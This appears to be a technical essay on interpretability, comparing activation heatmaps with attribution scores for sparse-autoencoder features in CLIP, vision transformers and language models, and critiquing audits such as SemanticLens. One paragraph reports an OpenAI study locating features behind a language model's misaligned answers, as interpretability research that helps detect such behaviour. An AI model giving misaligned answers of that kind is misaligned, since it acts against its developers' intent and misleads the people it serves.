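When Dreyer and colleagues averaged scores over 500 random images instead of images from the class, every score that depends on the images did much worse, and the logit lens performed best. A feature's average activation on unrelated images is therefore an even weaker guide to its importance for a class than its activation on the image in question.

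### Activation as a rough filter

Despite these results, Dreyer and colleagues suggest that activations can serve as an "output-agnostic proxy for relevance". They used activations this way when they searched CLIP for concepts that matched none of the labels they expected. The search wasn't tied to a particular text, so they kept features whose activation averaged more than 3.0 over the 20 images that activated them most strongly. These included features for clip art, game renderings and US states.

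Activation can help decide which features to examine. The attribution formula gives a feature with zero activation a score of zero for every text, while a strongly active feature can have a large effect for some texts. But activation doesn't show which of two active features matters more for a given text.

Features that fired strongly also tended to be easy to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues measured how similar each feature's 20 most strongly activating images looked, and this similarity correlated with activation on those images at 0.75. The features with the brightest heatmaps therefore also tend to have the most convincing example images, which could make users too confident that brightness indicates importance.

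Scores tied to a particular text can reveal mistakes that activations would not. For each class, Dreyer and colleagues recorded how much every feature normally contributed to the match between an image and the class name. Then, in images from outside the class that CLIP still confidently matched to it, they flagged features whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal. They checked these by hand and found more than 220 failure cases. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. A feature for construction machinery would have the same activation whether the text was "crane" or "heron", but it would probably contribute much more to the match with "crane".

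### Red skin and melanoma

The medical case in the same paper is a particularly clear example of how a feature's activation can differ from its effect on the prediction. Dreyer and colleagues took WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for images of skin lesions, and trained a linear classifier on its image vectors to separate melanoma from other lesions. Two of the most influential SAE features for the "non-melanoma" class responded to red or pink colour in the background. On average, they accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance.

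The researchers then made the test images redder. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if the classifier treated redness as a sign of a harmless lesion. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on the colour, but weaker evidence about the two features, because recolouring an image can change many other features.

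To reduce this reliance, Dreyer and colleagues trained a new classifier after adding random amounts of the red-hue direction to the image vectors. Extra redness lowered the new classifier's accuracy on melanoma by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 21 for the original. In the new classifier, the stronger of the two features counted as evidence *for* melanoma. They say this is medically valid if the redness is in the lesion.

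On each test image, the feature had the same activation under both classifiers because the image encoder and the SAE hadn't changed, but its effect on the diagnosis had reversed.

### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Researchers who work on language models describe a feature either by the texts that activate it (the input-side view) or by what it makes the model more likely to write (the output-side view). Suppose a feature is active after an opening bracket and raises the probability of a closing one. Its heatmap highlights opening brackets, so someone who labelled it from the heatmap might amplify it to get more of them, but the model would write closing brackets instead.

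In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual analysis of SAEs for relying only on input-side activations. They hypothesise that active features don't contribute equally to the output, and that only features with a strong causal influence are useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by changing its internal activations. Their method, GradSAE, adds gradients from the output to find the influential features. The first hypothesis is hard to dispute, since equal contributions would require differences in output weight to offset differences in activation exactly. The second matters more in practice because people often choose which features to steer by looking at the texts that activate them.

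OpenAI chose features by their effect when it investigated a language model that sometimes gave misaligned answers, ones that conflict with how its developers want it to behave. The researchers collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts, attributed each answer to SAE features, and selected the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two kinds of answer. They also looked up the words whose output vectors were most similar to each feature's direction. Many fitted the misaligned behaviour, including "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

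These words describe a feature from the output side and have the same limits as the logit lens. They reflect what the feature's direction would promote if it went straight to the output, and leave out what later layers do with it. OpenAI used attribution to choose candidate features, then measured each one's causal link to the misaligned behaviour in a separate step.

### SHAP scores and measured effects

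In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested how well attribution scores for features match the features' effects in a language model. Using GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, they recorded the features' activations at the last token of film reviews from SST-2. They then trained two small classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to predict from these activations whether a review was positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to a classifier's output.

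To measure the features' real effects in GPT-2, they set a feature to zero (ablation) or added to its activation (steering), then measured how the model's score for "wonderful" as the next word changed relative to its score for "awful". To remove the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, they compared each result with a run in which the SAE rebuilt the vector without any edit.

The main comparison covered 116 features that were active on at least 5% of the reviews and had a non-zero weight in the linear classifier. The table gives rank correlations between the average scores and the effects of steering at the last token, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

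| Classifier | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Classifier's weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Hidden layer | Size of the classifier's weights | −0.011 | – |

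Results with an asterisk remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The first row lists three methods together because they are mathematically identical for a linear classifier. With the hidden layer, the three attribution methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence of faithfulness.

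That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations are weaker evidence against the methods. For the linear classifier, SHAP calculates each feature's contribution exactly, so any mismatch with GPT-2 must come from the difference between the classifier and GPT-2, or from the way the scores were averaged and the features changed. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch because they wanted to judge the explanations by the language model's behaviour. But none of the methods used the gradient of GPT-2's own output, so the results don't count against activation times gradient as Dreyer and colleagues used it.

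Averaging the scores probably explains much of their failure to predict direction. In the linear classifier, a feature's score on a review is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation on 100 background reviews. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the activations on three reviews are 0, 0 and 6. If these reviews are also the background, the average activation is 2 and the scores are −1, −1 and 2, which sum to zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged over 2,000 other reviews from the same dataset, so their averages weren't exactly zero, but the signs may have depended largely on chance differences between the two samples. A feature's weight in the classifier keeps its sign, which could be why it predicted the direction of steering best.

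They also compared these averages with scores for individual reviews, this time using ablation on 100 reviews. With the linear classifier, the individual scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.41, and the averages at −0.27. Many features with high average scores were inactive in a given review, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Among only the active features, the individual scores lost their advantage (0.20 against 0.29), and with the hidden-layer classifier they did clearly worse than the averages (0.08 against 0.37). The individual scores still predicted the direction of the effects better with both classifiers.

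Activation helps only by separating features that ablation could affect from those it couldn't, as in Dreyer and colleagues' search for unexpected concepts. This can make a score look more faithful than it is among the features that ablation could affect.

In a final experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed each sentence's sentiment at a known place, either by deleting its only sentiment word or by adding a sentiment clause to the end of a neutral sentence. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones. It did so about 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

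Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because they read the features at the last token. After an addition, that token is part of the new clause, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. Their broader warning still applies to heatmaps. An absent feature leaves a heatmap dark, so the heatmap can't show that the feature's absence changed the output.

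### Learning the order from interventions

Matryoshka Attribution, a method by Arora and colleagues, takes a different approach to the trade-off between slow interventions and unreliable gradients. It learns to rank a model's components so that keeping only a few of the top-ranked ones preserves the model's behaviour. The components can be attention heads, single neurons or SAE features. For each training example, the method needs a second input that should produce a different answer.

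Every component has a score $s_j$, which starts at zero. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$ of components to keep and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = k,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the weights add up to $k$. A component with weight 0.7 passes on 70% of its own value and 30% of its value on the second input. The method runs the altered model, measures how well it still gives the original answer, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

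For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for $k = 2$. Every weight rises with $k$, so the smaller sets are nested inside the larger ones. Because training covers all sizes, one set of scores gives an order for any number of components.

Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first gradient has the form of activation times gradient, calculated on the partly altered model. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match a version of integrated gradients. Further training can correct these gradient estimates using the effects of changing many components together. Arora and colleagues add that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply, because the method learns a ranking of components for a chosen task instead of scores that must add up to the output.

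Matryoshka Attribution did significantly better than every baseline on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of language models and tasks, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. This held both for whole components and for the connections between them. The baselines included activation times gradient, integrated gradients, AttnLRP, the corrected gradients of Edin and colleagues, exact interventions on single components, and two other methods that learn which components to keep. Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6 on the public leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

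The method outperformed exact interventions, which supports the case for testing components together, since measuring them one at a time misses effects that two or more share. The leaderboard score is harder to interpret. It averages, over sets of different sizes, how much of the original model's preference for the right answer remains when only the selected components keep their values. Sets that reproduced the original preference at every size would score about 1. An average of 5.6 means that this preference was often far stronger in the altered models than in the original, presumably because the method removed components that reduced it.

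Arora and colleagues recognise that the score has no upper limit and depends mainly on large sets, so they add a second measure that gives more weight to small sets and counts how often the altered model still prefers the right answer. They report strong results on that measure too, including for SAE features in Llama 3.1.

The method requires a new training run for each task, and its scores describe the whole task. Activation times gradient can score the features of a single image in one backward pass, so it is more practical for explaining one prediction in an interactive tool.

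## What the substitution does to feature labels and model audits

In SemanticLens, the highlighted region determines a unit's name, and the name determines whether the unit counts as a legitimate reason for a prediction in an audit. A misplaced heatmap can therefore cause errors in the name and the audit without anyone seeing the heatmap itself.

### From the crop to the label

Dreyer and colleagues choose a unit's example images without a heatmap, so the top images for a bird feature will be pictures of birds, even if the feature is active over the sky in all of them. The heatmap affects only how those images are cropped, so a tight crop will show sky if the bright region is over the sky.

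The average of the crops' embeddings, their vectors in a second model $F$ such as CLIP, then represents the unit:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x),$$

where $E_k$ is the set of crops for unit $k$, usually 30 of them. Dreyer and colleagues describe the averaging as smoothing that reduces noisy background signals. This works well if the unwanted content differs from crop to crop.

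Suppose that a crop of a bird, a crop of sky and a crop of any other background have embeddings of length one at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between the average and each concept then depends on how many of the 30 crops miss the bird, and on what they show instead:

| Crops without the bird | What they show | Similarity to "bird" | Similarity to "sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ten different backgrounds, one of them sky | 0.99 | 0.05 |
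| 10 | Sky | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 20 | Twenty different backgrounds, one of them sky | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 20 | Sky | 0.45 | 0.89 |

If the backgrounds differ, "bird" is the top label by a wide margin even when two thirds of the crops miss the bird. If the backgrounds are all sky, the label changes to "sky", and adding more examples wouldn't help. The average over 30 examples is stable, but it can still be based on the wrong part of the image.

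Vision transformers probably make the repeated kind of error fairly often, because high-norm tokens tend to appear on uniform patches and photographs of the same subject tend to have similar backgrounds. But because the cropping threshold is loose, some crops may include the bird, which could make the label vague instead of wrong.

To choose a label, SemanticLens compares the average with the embedding $\vartheta_t$ of each text $t$ on a list, and subtracts the similarity to an empty text:

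$$a_k(t) = \cos(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_{\mathrm{empty}}, \vartheta_k).$$

The text with the highest score becomes the label if its score is above a threshold, which was 0.025 in one analysis. The default list includes "bird", "beak" and "sky", so it contains both right and wrong answers. The subtraction can't correct a bad crop, because the second term is the same for every text. It only affects whether the highest-scoring text passes the threshold.

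If all 30 crops missed the bird and showed different backgrounds, no background would have a similarity above 0.18, and the unit might get no label. This would be fairly harmless, because Dreyer and colleagues recommend inspecting unlabelled units by hand.

### From the label to the audit

For an audit, the user writes two lists of concepts for a class, one valid and one spurious. For each unit, SemanticLens then finds the best match on each list:

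$$a_k^{\mathrm{valid}} = \max_{t \in \mathrm{valid}} a_k(t), \qquad a_k^{\mathrm{spur}} = \max_{t \in \mathrm{spurious}} a_k(t).$$

It also computes each unit's relevance to the class. Ideally, every relevant unit has a positive valid score and a negative spurious score.

An error too small to change the label can still change these scores. If the unit with ten crops of sky has a similarity of 0.2 to the empty text, it scores 0.69 for "bird" and 0.25 for "sky". The label is still "bird", but the unit now counts as both valid and spurious. If the ten crops had shown different backgrounds, "sky" would have scored −0.15 and the unit would have passed.

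A user who sees twenty crops of sky might conclude that the model recognises birds by the sky and remove a unit that actually responds to beaks. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because people who investigate a suspicious unit may discover that its label is wrong, but they have little reason to investigate one that passed the audit. Suppose a unit responds to water, and attention carries this information to the tokens over a duck. The crops show ducks, so the unit gets the label "duck" and passes the audit, although the model is using water as a shortcut.

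The relevance scores don't solve this problem, because they measure how much a unit contributes to a class, whatever the unit is named. Activation heatmaps don't depend on the class, so an audit of a ViT would need an attribution method to measure this contribution even if it used activations for the crops.

### What SemanticLens audited

The audits that Dreyer and colleagues describe in detail don't have this problem. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet50v2 and VGG-16, and cropped the examples with CRP.

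Their main example is the ImageNet class "ox". In ResNet50v2, they found relevant units for valid concepts, such as curved horns, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people. Many of the training photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen, which could explain the association.

To test it, they used an image generator to make pictures of these things without an ox. They measured how well the model's "ox" score separated the generated pictures from real photographs of oxen, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Separation was above 0.98 when the pictures contained only one of the three concepts. It fell to 0.91 when the pictures contained all three, and "ox" was then among the model's top five classes for more than half of them.

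The audit of VGG-16 had found no reliance on palm trees. When the researchers replaced savanna with palm trees in the generated pictures, ResNet50v2's output changed much more than VGG-16's, as the audits had suggested. This is good evidence for the palm-tree label, because the test changes the image and records the output without using a heatmap.

They also audited 26 other ImageNet classes in ResNet50v2 and found that none relied only on units with valid concepts. For example, a unit for snow was relevant to "shovel". The finding depends partly on the lists of valid concepts, which contain about 15 short phrases per class. A unit for a legitimate concept missing from the list would also fail to match.

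In a medical example, researchers identified 40 of the 512 units in the penultimate layer of a VGG-16 melanoma detector as responding to artefacts, such as red skin, plasters and rulers, and removed them. The model remained almost as sensitive to these artefacts as before. Retraining it on images with artificially added artefacts reduced this sensitivity much more. So even with attribution crops, the labelled units didn't account for most of the model's reliance on the artefacts.

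### A comparison between ResNets and transformers

The SemanticLens work includes vision transformers (ViTs) in a comparison of how easy different models are to interpret. One measure, clarity, is the average cosine similarity between every pair of a unit's example embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues found lower clarity in ViTs than in ResNets. They suggest this is because ViTs often have no ReLU, and without one a single unit can combine several signals.

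The crops could also contribute to the difference, because they came from CRP for the ResNets and from token activations for the ViTs. In the simplified example with right angles, 30 crops of birds have a clarity of 1. If ten of them show different backgrounds instead, only 190 of the 435 pairs match, and clarity falls to 0.44. The unit would still get the label "bird", but it would look much harder to interpret. The explanation based on ReLU may be correct, but this comparison can't separate it from the effect of the crops.

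Using patch activations creates a further problem here because the comparison concerns units just before the classifier. Two of the three ViTs classify images from the class token alone. If their heatmaps came from the patch tokens' activations after the last block, they showed values that had no effect on the prediction. The third ViT averages its patch tokens, so it doesn't have this problem.

Dreyer and colleagues found correlations above 0.74 between their measures and people's judgements. But all the examples in their studies came from ResNets, so the agreement doesn't show whether clarity works equally well with activation crops.

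### How good are the labels?

Dreyer and colleagues also tested the labels with generated images. For each concept on a list, they made 40 images and measured the unit's average activation on them. They then rescaled each unit's averages so that the highest became 1 and the lowest 0. A label's score is the rescaled average for its concept.

They compared SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, two methods that use whole images. CLIP-Dissect matches a unit's activations across many images with CLIP's estimates of which concepts those images contain. INVERT instead uses existing annotations of the images. The table gives averages over five convolutional networks, with 200 units from each:

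| Source of the labels | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paco | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Broden | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

Dreyer and colleagues suggest that cropping helps SemanticLens recognise small details, such as the many object parts and attributes in Paco. But Broden also includes object parts, and CLIP-Dissect did better there. SemanticLens's lead on Paco is also smaller than the gain from writing "a photograph of a" before each label, which raised its average score over the three datasets from 0.50 to 0.54.

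These results don't show how activation crops affect labels, because the tests included no ViTs and didn't compare different crops of the same examples. The same procedure could measure the effect if one labeled the same ViT units twice, once from activation crops and once from AttnLRP crops, and compared the scores. A bird feature mislabeled "sky" should score badly, because most generated pictures of the sky wouldn't activate it.

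Including labels from uncropped images would also be useful. If a bird feature is active over the sky, a crop around the activation could miss the bird, but the whole image contains it. CLIP-Dissect does well without cropping, so leaving the images whole might be safer than cropping them in the wrong place.

### Attribution in two steps

To show that a model uses a shortcut, an audit has to connect part of the image to a feature and the feature to the prediction. One can do this by attributing the prediction to the feature, then attributing the feature to part of the image.

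The first has the class score $y$ as its target and scores the features. With activation times gradient, feature $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_t a_{jt}\, g_{jt}, \qquad g_{jt} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{jt}},$$

where $a_{jt}$ is its activation at token $t$. The second attribution has the feature as its target and scores the image patches. Since a feature may be active at several tokens, it makes sense to weight each activation by its effect on the prediction:

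$$T_j(x) = \sum_t g_{jt}\, a_{jt}(x).$$

Here the gradients $g_{jt}$ stay fixed at the values from the first step, and the method attributes $T_j$ to the patches.

Suppose a bird feature has activation 0.9 at the sky token and 0.2 at the beak token, and the score's gradients with respect to these activations are 0 and 5. The feature contributes 0.9 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the score, all of it through the beak token. An attribution that started from the most active token would explain the sky activation, which contributed nothing. SemanticLens starts from the most active token when it makes crops with CRP. This is reasonable for naming a unit, but it could be misleading when explaining a single prediction.

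The first step takes one forward and one backward pass for all the features together. The second takes one backward pass for each feature we trace, so the two steps take one forward and eleven backward passes for the ten most relevant features. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, this equals about 23 forward passes. Using leave-one-out for the second step would take 196 extra forward passes however many features we trace, so it would use less compute only for about 100 features or more.

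Starting from the prediction also makes it practical to audit a large dictionary. If 50 features are relevant to a class, cropping 30 examples of each takes 1,500 backward passes, whereas doing this for all the features in PatchSAE would take about 1.5 million.

For a ViT, AttnLRP can perform both steps, though its rules for attention are disputed. CaFE performs the second step for SAE features, and Muench and colleagues combine relevance propagation with concept discovery in models of stained tissue. In both steps, an attribution is only a hypothesis about the cause, which can be tested by changing the image or the feature.

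### Finding the words behind a language feature

To label a feature in a language model, researchers often show another model passages with the words where the feature is active highlighted, and ask it to name the feature. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that the highlighted words may not be the ones that caused the activation. Their method, CircuitLens, looks for the words that did.

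It works on a similar kind of feature to Anthropic's attribution graphs. For a feature at token $t$, CircuitLens calculates how much each attention head contributed by reading from token $s$:

$$C_{ts} = \alpha_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^{\top} f\big) \cdot r_s.$$

Here $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention weight, $r_s$ is the vector at token $s$ before the attention layer, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output maps, and $f$ is the direction the feature responds to. In the earlier example of one head and two tokens, the beak contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the feature at the sky token, and the sky contributes 0.1 × 0 = 0.

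CircuitLens keeps the most active token and the tokens with unusually large contributions, and masks the rest of the passage. It also groups passages in which the same heads and earlier features activated the feature. A language model then describes each group and combines the descriptions.

Looking at the words that contributed to a feature's activation can help explain what the feature responds to. The words where one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was active had no clear pattern, but the contributing words showed that it responded to things the text had already mentioned, or had marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former".

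But CircuitLens doesn't always trace the feature back to the input. The vector $r_s$ comes from inside the network, and in a late layer it may already contain information from other words. If a head in layer 11 reads from the word "the", the formula identifies that position, although the relevant information may have come from a noun several words earlier. Like CP-LRP, the method also leaves out why the head attended to that position.

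Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared CircuitLens's feature descriptions with ones based on activations, using a language model as the judge. When both methods used the same 2.3 billion tokens, CircuitLens generally did better, especially at describing the inputs that activate a feature. With only 24 million tokens, it was still competitive. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attribution, because CircuitLens also masks and groups passages differently.

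The WeightLens method looks for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. It finds candidate words from the model's weights, then runs the model to check that these words activate the feature. It found such words for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. For these features, highlighting the active word usually identifies the cause. Where WeightLens found no suitable words, the descriptions based on activations were also worse. We would expect this if activations are least informative when context matters, but such features may also be harder to describe by any method.

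CircuitLens can also measure which words a feature helps to produce, but this takes a lot of computation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues generate 15 new tokens for each passage and run a forward and a backward pass for each token. For 100 passages, that makes 1,500 forward and 1,500 backward passes per feature.

### Changing features by hand

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied the step from prediction to feature in a newer version of the SemanticLens web tool. The tool uses SAEs on CLIP's image vectors and ranks features by activation times gradient. Users can then scale a feature's activation from zero to double its original value and see how the prediction changes.

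Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used the tool to investigate two errors. In one, text written on an image caused CLIP to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in the image moved the predicted profession towards a lower-status one. The participants first saw only the attributions and example images, and later got access to the controls.

All eight corrected both errors. Six said afterwards that they based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. Before they had the controls, two had expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. Since everyone saw the attributions first, practice with the tool may also have contributed to the shift.

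One participant fixed the prediction error caused by text after four attempts without recognising the problem or the feature responsible. A successful correction in this study is therefore weak evidence that the user had the right explanation.

The controls also can't test whether a feature has the right name. Suppose removing a feature called "woman" changes the prediction from "nurse" to "doctor". This shows that the feature affected the prediction, but we still don't know whether it responds to the person's face, clothes or surroundings. The workflow doesn't attribute the feature's activation to parts of the image, so users have to guess from the example images what it responds to. Guessing was easier here because the text and the change of gender were plainly visible. One participant asked for a case they couldn't have worked out on their own.

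Labarta and colleagues report that seven participants valued the example images, while four found the written descriptions confusing. Three worried that changing one feature might affect other features, and three pointed out that fixing one image doesn't show that the same change would help elsewhere.

### When an activation heatmap is enough

Activations are the right quantity for finding examples of a feature. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* supports this use, arguing that a concept's highest activations reliably signal its presence. A bird feature that is strongest over the sky can still correctly indicate that the picture contains a bird. The position of the activation matters little if we want to retrieve similar pictures and look at them whole.

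A feature can also respond to what is under the bright region of its activation heatmap. To check this, we can blank the rest of the image and run the model again. If the activation stays about the same, the bright region is probably enough to activate the feature. If it disappears, as it would in the two-token example, the blanked area contained something the feature depends on. The check takes one forward pass per example, or 30 for a typical label. However, blanking most of an image can give misleading results.

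Without such a check, a heatmap isn't enough to show what caused a feature to activate, and even a correctly located feature may not affect the prediction. An audit for shortcuts needs evidence of both what activated the feature and how the feature affects the prediction. It should also test the suspected shortcut on new images, as Dreyer and colleagues did with palm trees and carts. They knew from the labels which pictures to generate. If they had labeled a water feature "duck" based on an activation crop, they would have had no reason to test the model on pictures of water without ducks.
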